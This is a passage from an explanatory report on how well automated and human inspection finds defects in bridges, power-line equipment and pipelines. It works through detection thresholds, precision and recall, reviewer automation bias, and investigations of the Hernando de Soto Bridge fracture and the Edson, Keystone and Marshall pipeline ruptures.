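| Large crack, length | 115.1 in. | 112.2 in. | 2.6% |
| Large crack, width | 0.91 in. | 0.97 in. | 6% |
| Fine crack, length | not stated | 56.3 in. | 3.5% |
| Fine crack, width | not stated | 0.022 in. | 9% |
| Spall, area | 3.26 sq. ft. | 3.05 sq. ft. | 7% |

These errors are small, especially for a crack about half a millimeter wide. But the software had already found all three defects, so the comparison shows how accurately it measured their size, not how many others it missed. Supporting the claim about traditional inspection would have required a bridge with a known list of defects and inspectors searching the same surfaces.

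The camera's distance from the bridge also matters. The report illustrates the detection of 0.022-inch cracks with a photograph taken from 4 feet away. At the study's main test bridge, one drone flew about 50 feet from the structure and the other about 180 feet. With the same camera, a pixel covers 12.5 times as much width from 50 feet as from 4 feet. The Institute for Transportation acknowledges that greater distance reduces detail, but it also shows the software marking a small crack in a photograph of this bridge.

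### PG&E's connector model

A single score for Waldo, PG&E's program for finding risky connectors in inspection photographs, can leave out the different consequences of its errors. Filsinger Energy Partners traces the program to 2024, when failures of splices, clamps and connectors were the leading equipment-related cause of reportable fires in dangerous weather. Three types of connector caused 65% of connector ignitions from 2021 to 2024. PG&E may use the results to decide where to clear vegetation around poles, so a wrong flag could waste a crew's time and a miss could leave dry brush below a risky connector.

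Waldo has flagged about 160,000 locations on 300,000 poles. If its tested precision of 79% to 94% holds in the field, the number of wrong flags is between:

160,000 × (1 − 0.94) = 9,600

160,000 × (1 − 0.79) = 33,600

The number of risky connectors it missed cannot be calculated, because the monitor's report does not give Waldo's recall. Suppose its precision is 90%, so that 144,000 flags are correct. Very different numbers of misses would fit the same result:

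| Recall | Risky connectors in total | Missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 151,600 | 7,600 |
| 80% | 180,000 | 36,000 |
| 60% | 240,000 | 96,000 |

PG&E could estimate how many poles with risky connectors the software missed by having inspectors check a random sample of the roughly 140,000 unflagged poles. If 50 poles in a sample of 1,000 had a risky connector, that would suggest about 7,000 missed poles. Sampling would cost far less than checking every photograph, though the estimate would still leave out connectors that the photographs do not show.

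The precision may also change if PG&E uses Waldo across its whole system, as it is considering, because risky connectors may be rarer there than on the poles processed so far. For example, a program might flag 90% of the poles that have a risky connector and 10% of the poles that don't. Its precision would be 90% if half the poles had a risky connector, but 50% if only one in ten did.

### The trial of 230 models

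PG&E is running a separate trial of about 230 models to test whether software can find defects such as cracks, flash marks and contamination, as well as identify equipment, as Waldo does. About 40 suppliers responded to the company's initial request, and 14 took part in the tests. PG&E is using its own photographs, which avoids some of the problems of public datasets, but Filsinger Energy Partners give no scores, so the trial provides no public evidence of how well the models worked.

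Another problem with testing so many models is that the best score is likely to be too high. Suppose all 230 really find 80% of defects and PG&E tests each on the same 100 defects. If the models' errors were independent, luck alone would give the best one a score of about 90%. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, which reduces the effect but probably doesn't eliminate it. PG&E can correct for this by testing the chosen model on photographs that weren't used in the selection.

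The company planned to have its own experts check the software's output in the final tests. To measure recall, the experts would also need to search some of the photographs without seeing the software's marks.

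## Setting alarm thresholds and reviewing what the software flags

Image-reading software gives each possible defect a confidence score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. With any given software, lowering this threshold reduces missed defects but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Better software can reduce both kinds of error.

### What a higher threshold saves and loses

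Suppose a drone inspection produces 10,000 images, 50 of which show a serious defect. The software has a recall of 90% and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound images:

real alarms = 50 × 0.90 = 45

false alarms = 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498

share of alarms that are real = 45 ÷ 543 ≈ 8%

Although the software classifies 95% of images correctly, a reviewer will have to reject about eleven of every twelve alarms. Only one image in 200 shows a defect, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

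The table shows what happens when the operator moves the threshold, assuming that the scores of images with and without defects follow two bell curves of equal width. Review time is calculated at eight seconds per alarm, the pace of the reviewers at the Merendreebrug in Belgium.

| Threshold | Serious defects flagged | False alarms | Serious defects missed | Review time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
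| Low | 49 | 1,990 | 1 | 4.5 hours |
| Original | 45 | 498 | 5 | 72 minutes |
| High | 36 | 100 | 14 | 18 minutes |
| Very high | 22 | 10 | 28 | 4 minutes |

Switching from the original threshold to the high one saves 54 minutes but misses nine serious defects that the original caught. It also raises precision from 8% to 26%, so a buyer who looks only at precision would think the software had improved. Switching from the original to the low threshold finds four more defects but adds about three hours and 20 minutes of work.

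An owner can set the threshold by comparing costs. An image is worth checking if:

chance of a defect × cost of missing it > cost of checking

At the original threshold, the 9,457 unflagged images still contain five serious defects, or about one in 1,900. If a reviewer costs $45 an hour and needs a minute to search an unmarked image, each check costs 75 cents. Even if the reviewer finds only half of the defects, checking every unflagged image pays for itself when a missed defect costs more than about $2,800. A serious defect on a bridge or power line can easily cost more than that. Finding the staff is more likely to be the obstacle, since the search would take nearly 160 hours.

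This calculation requires a probability, and a confidence score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of a defect. The owner first has to check how often images with a given score actually show a defect. The right threshold also depends on the defect, because a crack in a beam that holds up the bridge justifies many more false alarms than a crack in a curb.

Other settings can act as thresholds. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* describes software for concrete bridge decks that deletes short marks, which are often spurious, and keeps long, line-like ones. In the paper's evaluation, the software rarely missed cracks that formed continuous lines. But a length filter can delete real short cracks, and lowering the confidence threshold will not restore them.

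Written rules for human inspectors have the same effect. In 2024 PG&E moved low liquid in a type of fuse from a B tag to the less urgent E tag. The share of structures that received a B tag for a damaged fuse in aerial inspections of high-fire-threat districts then fell from 0.76% in 2024 to 0.09% in 2025, mostly because of the new rule. PG&E made the change because replacing a fuse often means replacing the crossarm and pole as well, and a company committee judged that this work carried about as much risk as waiting. However, Filsinger Energy Partners describes a 2025 ignition involving a liquid-filled fuse that had received an E tag 12 days earlier, though a crew might not have arrived in time even with a more urgent tag.

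### Ranking, discarding and second reading

A threshold matters most when nobody looks at the images below it. Companies can use the same software in three ways:

| Use of the software | What a person looks at | How a defect can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Every image, highest scores first | The reviewer runs out of time or attention before reaching it |
| Discarding | Only the flagged images | The software misses it, or the reviewer rejects a correct alarm |
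| Second reading | Every image, before seeing the software's marks | The reviewer and the software both miss it, or the reviewer rejects a correct mark |

PG&E is considering using the software to rank images, among other uses. In the example, a reviewer who starts with the 543 highest-scoring images, the first 5% of the queue, can find up to 45 of the 50 defects there, so repairs can begin sooner. The reviewer still has to go through the rest to find the remaining defects. After thousands of images without a defect, a manager may decide to stop the review, and the images left in the queue would then never be checked.

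Discarding images saves the most work, but reviewers can't find defects in images the software has discarded. The owner can estimate how many defects were lost this way by having someone search a random sample of the discarded images, but the sample has to be large. With five defects among 9,457 images, a sample of 1,000 has a 57% chance of containing none of them. With 20 defects, it would still contain none about one time in nine. Finding no defects in a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe to use alone.

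Second reading takes the most labor because a person searches all 10,000 images. Suppose the reviewer finds 65% of the defects, the average for inspectors in the Purdue trial, and accepts all the software's correct marks. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the software's, both miss about two of the 50 defects. If the reviewer overlooks everything the software misses, both miss five, the same number as with discarding.

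### How prompts change what reviewers notice

These calculations treat the reviewer's skill as fixed, but the software's marks can change how a person searches. Some of the clearest evidence comes from breast screening, where readers also search many images for a few serious findings. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 readers in Britain's national screening program to learn how incorrect AI suggestions affected how they searched mammograms and what they concluded. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

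Correct software suggestions did not change where mammogram readers looked, but incorrect ones did, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The greatest danger, according to the publication, may come when software wrongly reports a mammogram as clear, because the reader may then search it less thoroughly. Readers spent less time looking at images with false alarms but still rejected most of the wrong suggestions.

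If inspectors of bridges and power lines respond in the same way, they may only glance at an image in which the software marked nothing, and the company will still record that a person checked it. Ranking could have the same effect, since reviewers can tell that images near the end of the queue received low scores. In second reading, the company can avoid the problem by hiding the marks until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion, but reviewers may still search less carefully if they expect the software to catch what they miss.

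*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which video-game testers found more visual defects with help from a vision-language model, including subtle ones and several in the same scene. Their accuracy fell significantly when the model described a defect wrongly, and they were also misled when it missed a defect or raised a false alarm. Detailed background knowledge reduced some of this harm, although it did not significantly improve the accuracy of testers working without AI.

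The difference may be due to experience, although the tasks differed in many other ways. Most of the inspectors in the Purdue trial had seen very few real fatigue cracks, so they may be less able than experienced mammogram readers to recognize a false alarm. Showing reviewers examples of real defects and of the software's typical errors is a simple precaution, but these two experiments cannot show how much it would help on a bridge.

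### The Hernando de Soto Bridge

Reviewers can also miss a defect because they have been assigned to look for something else. The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi River from Memphis, Tennessee, into Arkansas. Its two main spans are steel arches, each 900 feet long. Hollow steel beams called tie girders hold the ends of each arch together, as a string holds a bow. If a tie girder breaks completely, the span can collapse.

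On May 11, 2021, inspectors from the engineering firm Michael Baker International were examining the cables of the Hernando de Soto Bridge when they noticed a large fracture in a tie girder below the deck. The girder was outside the firm's scope of work, according to its *Hernando de Soto Bridge Emergency Repairs*, but the inspectors immediately asked the authorities to stop traffic. The bridge fully reopened on August 2, after repairs and inspections costing about $10 million.

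Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021), in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, traced the fracture to two cracks in weld repairs made at the factory. The cracks probably formed within hours of the repairs, then stayed the same size for years before spreading in three sudden steps. The first was not visible from outside. The second broke through the outer face of the girder, and a kayaker's photograph from 2016 appears to show this crack. The third, after 2019, broke the rest of that side of the girder and the plate on top. Not counting traffic, the stress in the remaining steel had risen from about 40,000 to 88,000 pounds per square inch. The steel would begin to stretch permanently at about 110,000.

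Three days after the closure, ARDOT, the Arkansas transportation department, confirmed that a drone video from May 2019 showed damage in the same area. Santosuosso and colleagues include a frame from the video that shows the crack. ARDOT (2021) later explained that Michael Baker International had recorded the video while inspecting the cables and upper part of the bridge. According to ENR's *Beam Fracture on Closed Mississippi River Bridge*, the video was five hours long, and the firm used it only to assess the rods and connectors. ARDOT's director, Lorie Tudor, did not blame the firm, because inspecting the girder was the department's own job.

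ARDOT's inspectors examined the bridge in September 2019 and again in 2020 but did not report the crack. The department dismissed the inspector responsible both times. He said safety concerns about the inspection equipment had prevented him from spotting the fracture, but ARDOT rejected that explanation, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*.

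Software could have searched the whole video with little effort. Sampling one frame per second would give 18,000 images, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 900 false alarms, which would take two hours to review at eight seconds each. But a program set up to assess only rods and connectors would have ignored the girder too. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on defects outside the original task. In PG&E's pilot of wire inspections, reviewers who notice an immediate danger on a tower must report it, even though the company inspects towers separately.

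Technicians had also missed the original cracks when they tested the weld with ultrasound in 1982. They recorded a one-inch flaw, which they classified as acceptable, but missed the two cracks, which were about 7 and 8 inches long. A Tennessee transportation official suggests in UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) that the technicians tested too narrow a strip because they did not know the repairs had widened the weld.

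In 2011 the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) advised states to test welds in this type of steel unless they had already done so. Arkansas had the 1982 result for the I-40 bridge, so it did not repeat the test. One wrong negative result had excluded the weld from a later search, as happens when software discards an image.

After the fracture, the FHWA made such testing mandatory on similar bridges. But FHWA's *Non-Destructive Evaluation of Fracture Critical Members* (2022) still exempts welds with a documented earlier test, if it was done at least two or three days after welding, depending on the thickness of the steel. Under that wording, a state could still rely on a test as poor as the one in 1982.

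### What the Arkansas and federal reviews concluded

ARDOT first treated the missed crack mainly as one employee's failure. In its *2021 Annual Report*, the chief engineer called the miss "a very isolated event" but acknowledged a weakness in the program. The department's After Action Report, released in November 2021, found wider problems. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* quotes the report's finding that the crack "was visible at least as early as 2016". The dismissed inspector was responsible for that part of the bridge in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. The inspector who did the work in 2018 had never examined it before.

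The department had rules for rotating inspectors, and its records showed a change of lead inspector. But the same person kept inspecting the same arches, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's account of the report. Employees had raised concerns about the inspector's work, but managers did not adequately address them. The inspection reports also did not show who had examined each part of the bridge or when.

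The FHWA's separate review found no compliance issues. ARDOT inspected the bridge every year, twice as often as federal rules required, but still missed the crack. *National Roadshow Series* (Tudor, 2022) lists 18 commendations from the review and 18 recommendations in areas such as quality control, inspection procedures and resources. According to the Memphis television station WREG, the reviewers also heard that managers had announced many policy changes by email, which made them hard for inspectors to track.

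ARDOT agreed to put a professional engineer on site for inspections of large or complex bridges, to stop assigning the same inspector to such a bridge twice in a row, and to repeat the ultrasonic tests periodically. It also planned to give drones to all ten districts. A drone had filmed this crack two years before anyone acted, so more drones will help only if someone searches the images for defects beyond the immediate task.

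### PG&E's cancelled tags

PG&E has a different problem. Its inspectors report many conditions that the company later decides not to repair. In 2025, its review teams cancelled 37,309 tags, 14% of the 268,702 they examined. The recorded reason for 30,656 of these cancellations was that no compelling or regulatory condition existed. Nearly all the cancelled tags were of low urgency, and only 41 were B tags. More than half had been open since 2022 or 2023.

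The largest review team cancelled 29,365 tags. PG&E estimates that its cancellations in areas of high fire risk avoided about $233 million in costs, or at least $7,900 per cancelled tag. The company calls these savings "soft" because it might not have done the work that year anyway.

Over-reporting also makes it harder to pick out urgent defects. At the end of 2025, PG&E had about 202,500 open E tags in high-fire-threat districts. Filsinger Energy Partners, the independent monitor, examined 400 structures with open E tags, mostly older tags, and referred 19 to the company. PG&E raised the urgency of five, all first tagged between 2019 and 2021. None of the 27 structures with tags from 2024 or 2025 needed referral, which suggests some of the older defects had worsened since they were tagged.

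Cancelling tags shortens the queue, but it can also drop real defects from it. The monitor checked photographs and records for 33 of the most urgent cancellations in an early version of the data, one A tag and 32 B tags. It accepted 30 and asked PG&E about the other three. In two of these cases, crews had done the work. In the third, PG&E had cancelled a B tag for a pole because the work was supposedly complete, but had no evidence of a repair. A crew visited the site and found the defect still there, so PG&E reopened the tag.

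One wrong cancellation in 33 is 3%, but this rate cannot be applied to all 37,309 because the monitor chose urgent tags. The monitor also visited 30 poles with cancelled tags, many of them for woodpecker damage, and agreed with every decision. Even in a random sample, finding no errors in 30 poles would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. The monitor judged the poles by the latest instructions, but PG&E has revised its rules on woodpecker damage several times, so some of the original tags may have been correct when inspectors wrote them.

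The recorded reasons for cancelling tags are not fully reliable either. PG&E marked 14 of the 33 urgent cancellations as showing no compelling condition, but the monitor agreed on only eight. Of the other six, three appeared to be duplicates of other tags, two appeared to be completed repairs, and one had moved to a lower priority. The 30,656 tags cancelled for showing no compelling condition may therefore include real defects that PG&E had repaired or recorded elsewhere, so they are unreliable as training examples of sound equipment.

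Reviewers in other industries can also dismiss real defects, as a committee did when it downgraded a pipeline crack near Edson, Alberta. At PG&E, the monitor caught the wrongly cancelled pole tag because the repair records were missing. PG&E could probably have prevented that error by requiring a photograph of the finished work before anyone could close a tag as complete.

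## Reading pipeline inspection data: from sensor signal to reported crack

An in-line tool returns a long recording of magnetic or sound measurements instead of photographs. Analysts then work out which signals come from flaws, what type each flaw is and how deep it goes. A crack can go unreported because of an error at any of these steps, even if the tool passed over it with every sensor working.

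### What each tool can detect

The most common tools measure magnetic flux leakage. *A cascaded pipeline defect detection and size estimation method* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work. The tool magnetizes the steel close to its limit. In undamaged pipe, the field runs through the wall parallel to the pipe. Where metal is missing, some of the field leaks out of the wall, and sensors on the tool record the leaked field.

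A corrosion pit diverts the magnetic field, but a narrow crack running along the pipe is parallel to the field and barely disturbs it. Early tools also recorded only one component of the leaking field, so they were poor at detecting lengthwise grooves and cracks. This was a serious weakness because internal pressure stretches a pipe mainly around its circumference, which pulls lengthwise cracks open. Newer tools record the field in three directions, and some magnetize the pipe around its circumference so the field crosses lengthwise flaws.

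Ultrasonic tools come in two main kinds. One measures wall thickness. The other sends sound into the steel at an angle and detects echoes from cracks. Electromagnetic acoustic transducer (EMAT) tools do the same in gas pipelines.

| Tool | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, field along the pipe | Corrosion and other lost metal | Narrow lengthwise cracks |
| Magnetic, field around the pipe | Lengthwise grooves and some seam flaws | Very tight cracks |
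| Ultrasonic, wall thickness | Corrosion | Cracks, and places where the echo is lost |
| Ultrasonic, angled for cracks | Lengthwise cracks in liquid pipelines | Needs liquid between sensor and steel |
| EMAT | Cracks in gas pipelines | Harmless features can produce similar signals |

Overlapping flaws are harder to interpret. *A Review on Pipeline In-Line Inspection Technologies* (Ma, Liang and Zhou, 2025) lists them as a weakness of magnetic inspection, and they also affect EMAT tools. Stephan Eule, who develops crack-detection software at the pipeline inspection company ROSEN, says in *How AI Strengthens Crack Inspection* that clusters of cracks, marks left by the steel mill, rough surfaces, general corrosion and dents that lift the sensor off the steel can all produce similar EMAT signals. Analysts use signals from neighboring sensors and the pipeline's history to tell them apart.

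### From detection to reporting

The industry's main standard for describing how well these systems work is API 1163, *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (American Petroleum Institute, 2021). It is voluntary unless a regulator adopts it. US pipeline rules had adopted the 2013 edition, according to *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (Cuervo and McQueen, 2022).

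Under the standard, a supplier has to state the tool's probability of detection (POD), its probability of identification (POI) and the accuracy of its size estimates. Together with the owner's reporting criteria, these determine the probability of reporting (POR):

POR = POD × POI × chance that the measured size reaches the reporting threshold

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Pipeline transportation safety investigation report P24H0018* gives the figures for an EMAT tool from the supplier Baker Hughes. For a crack 2 mm deep and 50 mm long, the smallest the tool is specified to find, the POD is 90% and the POI is 80%:

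0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Even before any sizing error, the specification allows 28 of every 100 such cracks to go unreported. Ten give no usable signal, and analysts misclassify 18 of the other 90.

Sizing error removes more. The tool's depth estimates are within 1.1 mm of the true depth 80% of the time, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 mm if the errors follow a bell curve. With a reporting threshold of 2 mm, a crack exactly 2 mm deep has an even chance of measuring too small:

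| True depth | Chance of measuring at least 2 mm | POR, with POD at 90% and POI at 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 mm | 50% | 36% |
| 2.5 mm | 71% | 51% |
| 3.0 mm | 87% | 62% |
| 4.0 mm | 99% | 71% |

The POR for the deeper cracks should be higher than the table shows, because they are easier to detect and probably easier to identify. The owner could raise the POR for the shallowest cracks by lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 1 mm, the POR for a 2 mm crack would rise from 36% to 62%, but the report would also contain many more small cracks that need no repair.

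### The Edson rupture

On April 16, 2024, a 36-inch natural gas pipeline ruptured in a forest northwest of Edson, Alberta. The gas exploded and burned for three hours, leaving a crater 7 m deep and starting a 60-hectare wildfire. Nobody was injured. The pipeline belonged to a subsidiary of TC Energy, which operated it.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada attributes the rupture to stress corrosion cracking. The pipe's protective tape had come loose, which let groundwater reach the steel, and a crack formed in a groove of corrosion on the outside. A new compressor station 2.5 km upstream had opened two weeks before the rupture. On the morning of the rupture, its two compressors ran together for the first time to supply all three of the company's pipelines on the route. The pressure rose to 8,110 kPa, which was within the legal maximum of 8,270 kPa but was the highest pressure that part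 of the pipe had ever operated at.

In 2021, TC Energy had assessed the effect of the new station and found no additional risk to the pipeline, but it did not know about the crack. Baker Hughes had detected it with EMAT tools in 2013 and 2018, and both times classified it as a "crack field" 1 to 2 mm deep. That was below the reporting threshold, so neither report mentioned it.

The third EMAT inspection began in October 2022. It covered 191 km of the 205 km pipeline, or 93%, leaving out sections whose walls were too thick for the tool. The rupture occurred in a section that the tool did inspect, and there were no problems with the sensors or data quality.

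Analysis of the recording took place in several stages:

| Stage | Signals or features remaining |
|---|---:|
| Software marks possible features | Over 2 million |
| Analysts and quality control select possible cracks for senior review | Over 600 |
| Baker Hughes reports features to TC Energy | 9 |

The software marked the fatal crack, and an analyst kept it as a possible crack. During quality control, Baker Hughes classified it as a crack field with an estimated depth of 3.2 mm, above the 2 mm threshold, and sent it to a committee of four senior analysts.

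The four committee members first examined the signal separately, and three decided that it was not a reportable crack. After discussing it, all four agreed to downgrade it to "metal loss", a category that the crack report leaves out. They did not compare the signal with the 2013 and 2018 data, and the company's procedure did not require them to. Nobody recorded the reasons for the decision.

The new label had some basis, because the crack lay in corroded steel. But metal loss and a crack can occur in the same place, and a report that allows only one label can omit the more dangerous of the two. After the rupture, Baker Hughes reviewed the signal and concluded that the feature should have been classified as a "crack colony" 3.4 mm deep.

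The committee's rules favored caution, since a single analyst who believed a feature was a reportable crack could keep it in the report. But the analysts held their discussion before the final vote, so the majority could try to persuade the fourth analyst. A company could instead use the opinions analysts form separately and report any feature that even one of them considers a crack. That would add false calls, but TC Energy's report contained only nine features, so the company could have handled quite a few more.

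Earlier inspections would also have been useful. Baker Hughes analysts generally did not consult them, because knowing the previous answer could bias them. This precaution is reasonable for a first reading, but the history can't influence an opinion an analyst has already recorded. Here, analysts would have seen that the company had twice called the same place a crack field.

Baker Hughes now requires its committees to record why they downgrade a feature. This makes mistakes easier to trace, but a committee can still write down a plausible reason for a wrong decision.

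### How the crack compared with the forecast

At the rupture, the crack was 6.67 mm deep including the corrosion, about two-thirds of the wall thickness. TC Energy assumed that cracks on this pipeline grew by 0.3 mm a year. At that rate, a 3.4 mm crack would have deepened only 0.45 mm in the 18 months after the inspection, to just under 3.9 mm.

The crack may have grown quickly. If it was 3.4 mm deep in October 2022, it then grew about 2.2 mm a year, seven times the assumed rate. Alternatively, the tool may have underestimated its depth. If the crack grew at the assumed 0.3 mm a year, it was already about 6.2 mm deep at the inspection, and the estimate was 2.8 mm too low. An error that large should be rare, since according to the specification 90% of estimates are within 1.5 mm of the true depth.

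Corrosion may account for part of the gap. The deepest corrosion pit along the break was 3.51 mm deep and was directly associated with the crack. Subtracting it from 6.67 mm leaves about 3.2 mm, the same as the original estimate, so the tool may have measured only the crack below the pit. But a 2017 study of 169 features by TC Energy and Baker Hughes found that the tool sized cracks within corrosion better than its specification required. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada does not determine how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

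The earlier inspections would have been useful mainly for identifying the feature as a crack. They would not necessarily have given warning of fast growth, because growth from 1–2 mm in 2018 to 3.2 mm in 2022 implies a rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.55 mm a year, which is not far from TC Energy's assumption.

TC Energy's risk model allowed for undetected cracks. It assumed they were 2 mm deep, the tool's reporting threshold, and that they grew each year in pipe without a current inspection. At 0.3 mm a year, a 2 mm crack would take more than 15 years to reach 6.67 mm. The next inspection was due in 2025. The model could not account for a crack that the tool had measured at 3.2 mm and a committee had then removed from the results, because suppliers do not normally tell owners about such features.

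Even if Baker Hughes had reported the crack, TC Energy might not have dug it up immediately. The company acts at once on a crack if it is deeper than half the wall thickness or if its predicted failure pressure is too low. A 3.4 mm crack takes up 35% of the wall, and adding 1.1 or 1.5 mm for the tool's error brings this to 46% or 50%. The predicted failure pressure also depends on the crack's length, so that test might have prompted a dig. TC Energy would at least have known where the crack was when it raised the pressure.

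### The record of EMAT inspection

Ruptures caused by stress corrosion cracking have become less frequent on TC Energy's pipelines since the company adopted EMAT inspection. The Edson rupture was the company's first on a pipeline that an EMAT tool had inspected. It is also the only known case in which Baker Hughes's current process misidentified a feature that later caused a pipeline to fail. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada takes this as a sign that the process is reliable.

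This record is good evidence that EMAT tools find many dangerous cracks, although the industry also introduced other measures against this kind of cracking after public inquiries in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence about how many cracks analysts mislabel, because a mislabeled crack appears in the record only if it breaks the pipe. Many will stay small or grow slowly enough for a later inspection to catch them.

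Not inspecting is clearly worse. A gas pipeline that ruptured in Sissonville, West Virginia, in 2012 had not been inspected or tested since 1988, although its owner regularly inspected two larger pipelines nearby. According to the safety magazine ISHN, federal investigators concluded that an in-line inspection would probably have prevented the rupture. The cause was corrosion, which in-line tools detect more easily than cracks.

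### What verification digs measure

Pipeline owners check in-line inspections by digging up the pipe at some of the reported features and measuring them directly. The EMAT inspections of the Edson pipeline led to 32 digs from 2013 onward. Every feature that TC Energy uncovered either matched the tool's estimate within its stated error or was smaller than estimated.

These digs test sizing well, and they can also reveal false calls, when the crew finds no crack at the reported place. But TC Energy chose where to dig from a list that left out every missed crack, so no number of digs at those sites could have revealed the crack that ruptured. Like the published figures for PG&E's connector program, such digs give the precision but not the recall.

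A dig also exposes some pipe on either side of the reported feature, and a crew may find an unreported crack there. If each of the 32 digs exposed 12 m of pipe, about the length of one section, they covered 384 m, or 0.2% of the inspected distance. That pipe was also unrepresentative, because stress corrosion cracks tend to form in groups and the crew was digging next to one.

TC Energy also examines pipe that it uncovers for other reasons. This is a better way to look for cracks the tool missed, because the inspection report did not determine where to dig. Operators can also dig at randomly chosen places with vulnerable coating, run a second supplier's tool, or cut out old pipe and examine all of it in a laboratory. After the rupture, TC Energy ran another supplier's EMAT tool and a magnetic tool whose field runs around the pipe. A second tool can find some of the cracks the first one missed,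 but both may miss the same hard-to-detect cracks.

The way suppliers calculate POD can have a similar weakness. Baker Hughes uses both artificial flaws and real ones that owners have found in the field. The company can count misses fairly with the artificial flaws because it knows where it put them. But if most of the real flaws come from digs at places the tool reported, they will make its POD look too high. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reports that the tool has consistently exceeded its specifications for detection and sizing, but the error at Edson was in identification.

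### The Keystone rupture

A year after Edson, the Keystone Pipeline ruptured at a crack that inspections had failed to detect. The pipeline carries crude oil from Alberta to Illinois and Oklahoma. On April 8, 2025, it broke near Kathryn, North Dakota, and spilled about 3,500 barrels into a field. PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026) puts the total cost at $52.7 million.

The manufacturer joined the edges of the steel at an angle and misaligned the inner and outer welds, which concentrated stress along the seam. Vibration during transport from the factory in Florida probably started a crack that extended about 10% of the way through the wall. Changes in pressure then deepened the crack over 15 years to 79% of the wall's thickness, and the pipe burst.

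The pipeline's operators had inspected this segment five times since a similar rupture in October 2019:

| Date | Type of inspection | Suited to a lengthwise seam crack? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ultrasonic, for cracks | Yes |
| September 2020 | Ultrasonic, for cracks | Yes |
| July 2021 | Ultrasonic, for metal loss | No |
| October 2021 | Caliper, for the pipe's shape | No |
| November 2023 | Ultrasonic, for cracks around the pipe | No |

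The pipeline had five inspections in less than four years, but only the two in 2020 had a good chance of detecting this crack. Nobody ran a suitable tool in the four and a half years before the rupture.

Engineers hired to find the cause calculated how deep the crack had been in 2020. They started from a crack through 10% of the wall, added the growth that the recorded pressure changes would have caused, and arrived at 30% to 50% of the wall, or about 3 to 5 mm. Neither inspection detected it. The depth was calculated rather than measured, but even the low end of the range is deeper than the smallest crack the Edson tool should have found according to its supplier's specification.

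Two independent misses would be unlikely, so a shared cause is more probable. For example, the misaligned weld may have affected the echoes in the same way both times, although PHMSA does not identify a cause.

PHMSA says the operators could also have used a spike pressure test. The operator fills the pipe with water and briefly raises the pressure far above normal. Any crack large enough to fail at that pressure breaks the pipe during the test, whether or not an analyst would have recognized its signal, and the pipe spills water instead of oil.

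The test that PHMSA describes would have stressed the steel to between 103% and 105% of its specified minimum yield strength. On this pipeline, that means a pressure of roughly 1,850 to 1,890 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than the 1,252 at which the pipe broke. A test shortly before the rupture would almost certainly have broken the pipe at the crack. In 2020, when the crack was much shallower, the pipe might have survived. An operator would therefore have to repeat the test often enough to catch cracks that grow between tests, and each test takes the pipeline out of service.

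The 2019 rupture, near Edinburg, North Dakota, also began at a misaligned seam in pipe from the same manufacturer, and earlier in-line inspections had failed to identify the cracking there. In response, the operator changed its inspection program to target cracks in and beside the seam, but the revised program missed the crack near Kathryn.

### Earlier ruptures

In 2010 a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, at a spot where an ultrasonic inspection had detected cracking five years earlier. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, found that the way the flaw had been classified was one reason the company did not dig up the pipe.

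A junior analyst at the inspection supplier classified the flaw as a "crack field", meaning a group of stress corrosion cracks. A supervisor changed this to "crack-like", meaning a single crack. Enbridge dug up every crack field whose longest crack exceeded 2.5 inches, but dug up a single crack only if it was deeper than 40% of the wall or the calculated failure pressure was too low. The supplier later concluded that the junior analyst had been right and that the longest crack in the group was 3.5 inches, so the flaw would have qualified for a dig under its original label.

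The supplier first put the crack's depth at 22% of the wall thickness, but a newer method applied to the same signals gave 32%. The tool had also recorded the wall as 0.285 inches thick instead of the actual 0.254 inches, and Enbridge used the larger figure to calculate the pipe's strength. A separate inspection in 2004 had found corrosion at the same place, as deep as 34% of the wall thickness. The crack tool's estimate did not include corrosion of this kind, and Enbridge had no procedure requiring its corrosion and crack teams to combine their findings.

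Enbridge had never tested this pipeline with water pressure after building it. The company told the NTSB that in-line inspection, done properly, was better than pressure testing at keeping a pipeline reliable. In-line tools can find cracks years before they are large enough to make the pipe fail a pressure test. But the owner benefits only if the crack is reported with roughly the right type and depth.

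Another Enbridge pipeline ruptured near Glenavon, Saskatchewan, in 2007, after an inspection underestimated the depth of a fatigue crack at its deepest point. Enbridge also underestimated how fast the crack would grow. The cracks near Edinburg and Kathryn went undetected, while the error at Glenavon was in sizing, at Edson in identifying the type of defect, and at Marshall in both. A better sensor might have helped detect the missed cracks, but it would not have corrected a committee's decision or made two teams share their data.

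### Machine learning on inspection signals

Software already does the first part of the work. At Edson, it reduced the recording to about two million possible features. Researchers are now trying to automate more of the later steps. Most published tests use magnetic data from corrosion or machined grooves, so they provide little evidence about finding cracks.

Chen and colleagues built a test pipeline 103 m long near Beijing and cut 134 grooves of known size into it. A winch pulled a magnetic tool with 240 sensor channels through the pipe. The researchers turned the signals into colored images and trained YOLOv11, a widely used image detector, to find the grooves in them. A second network estimated the grooves' size.

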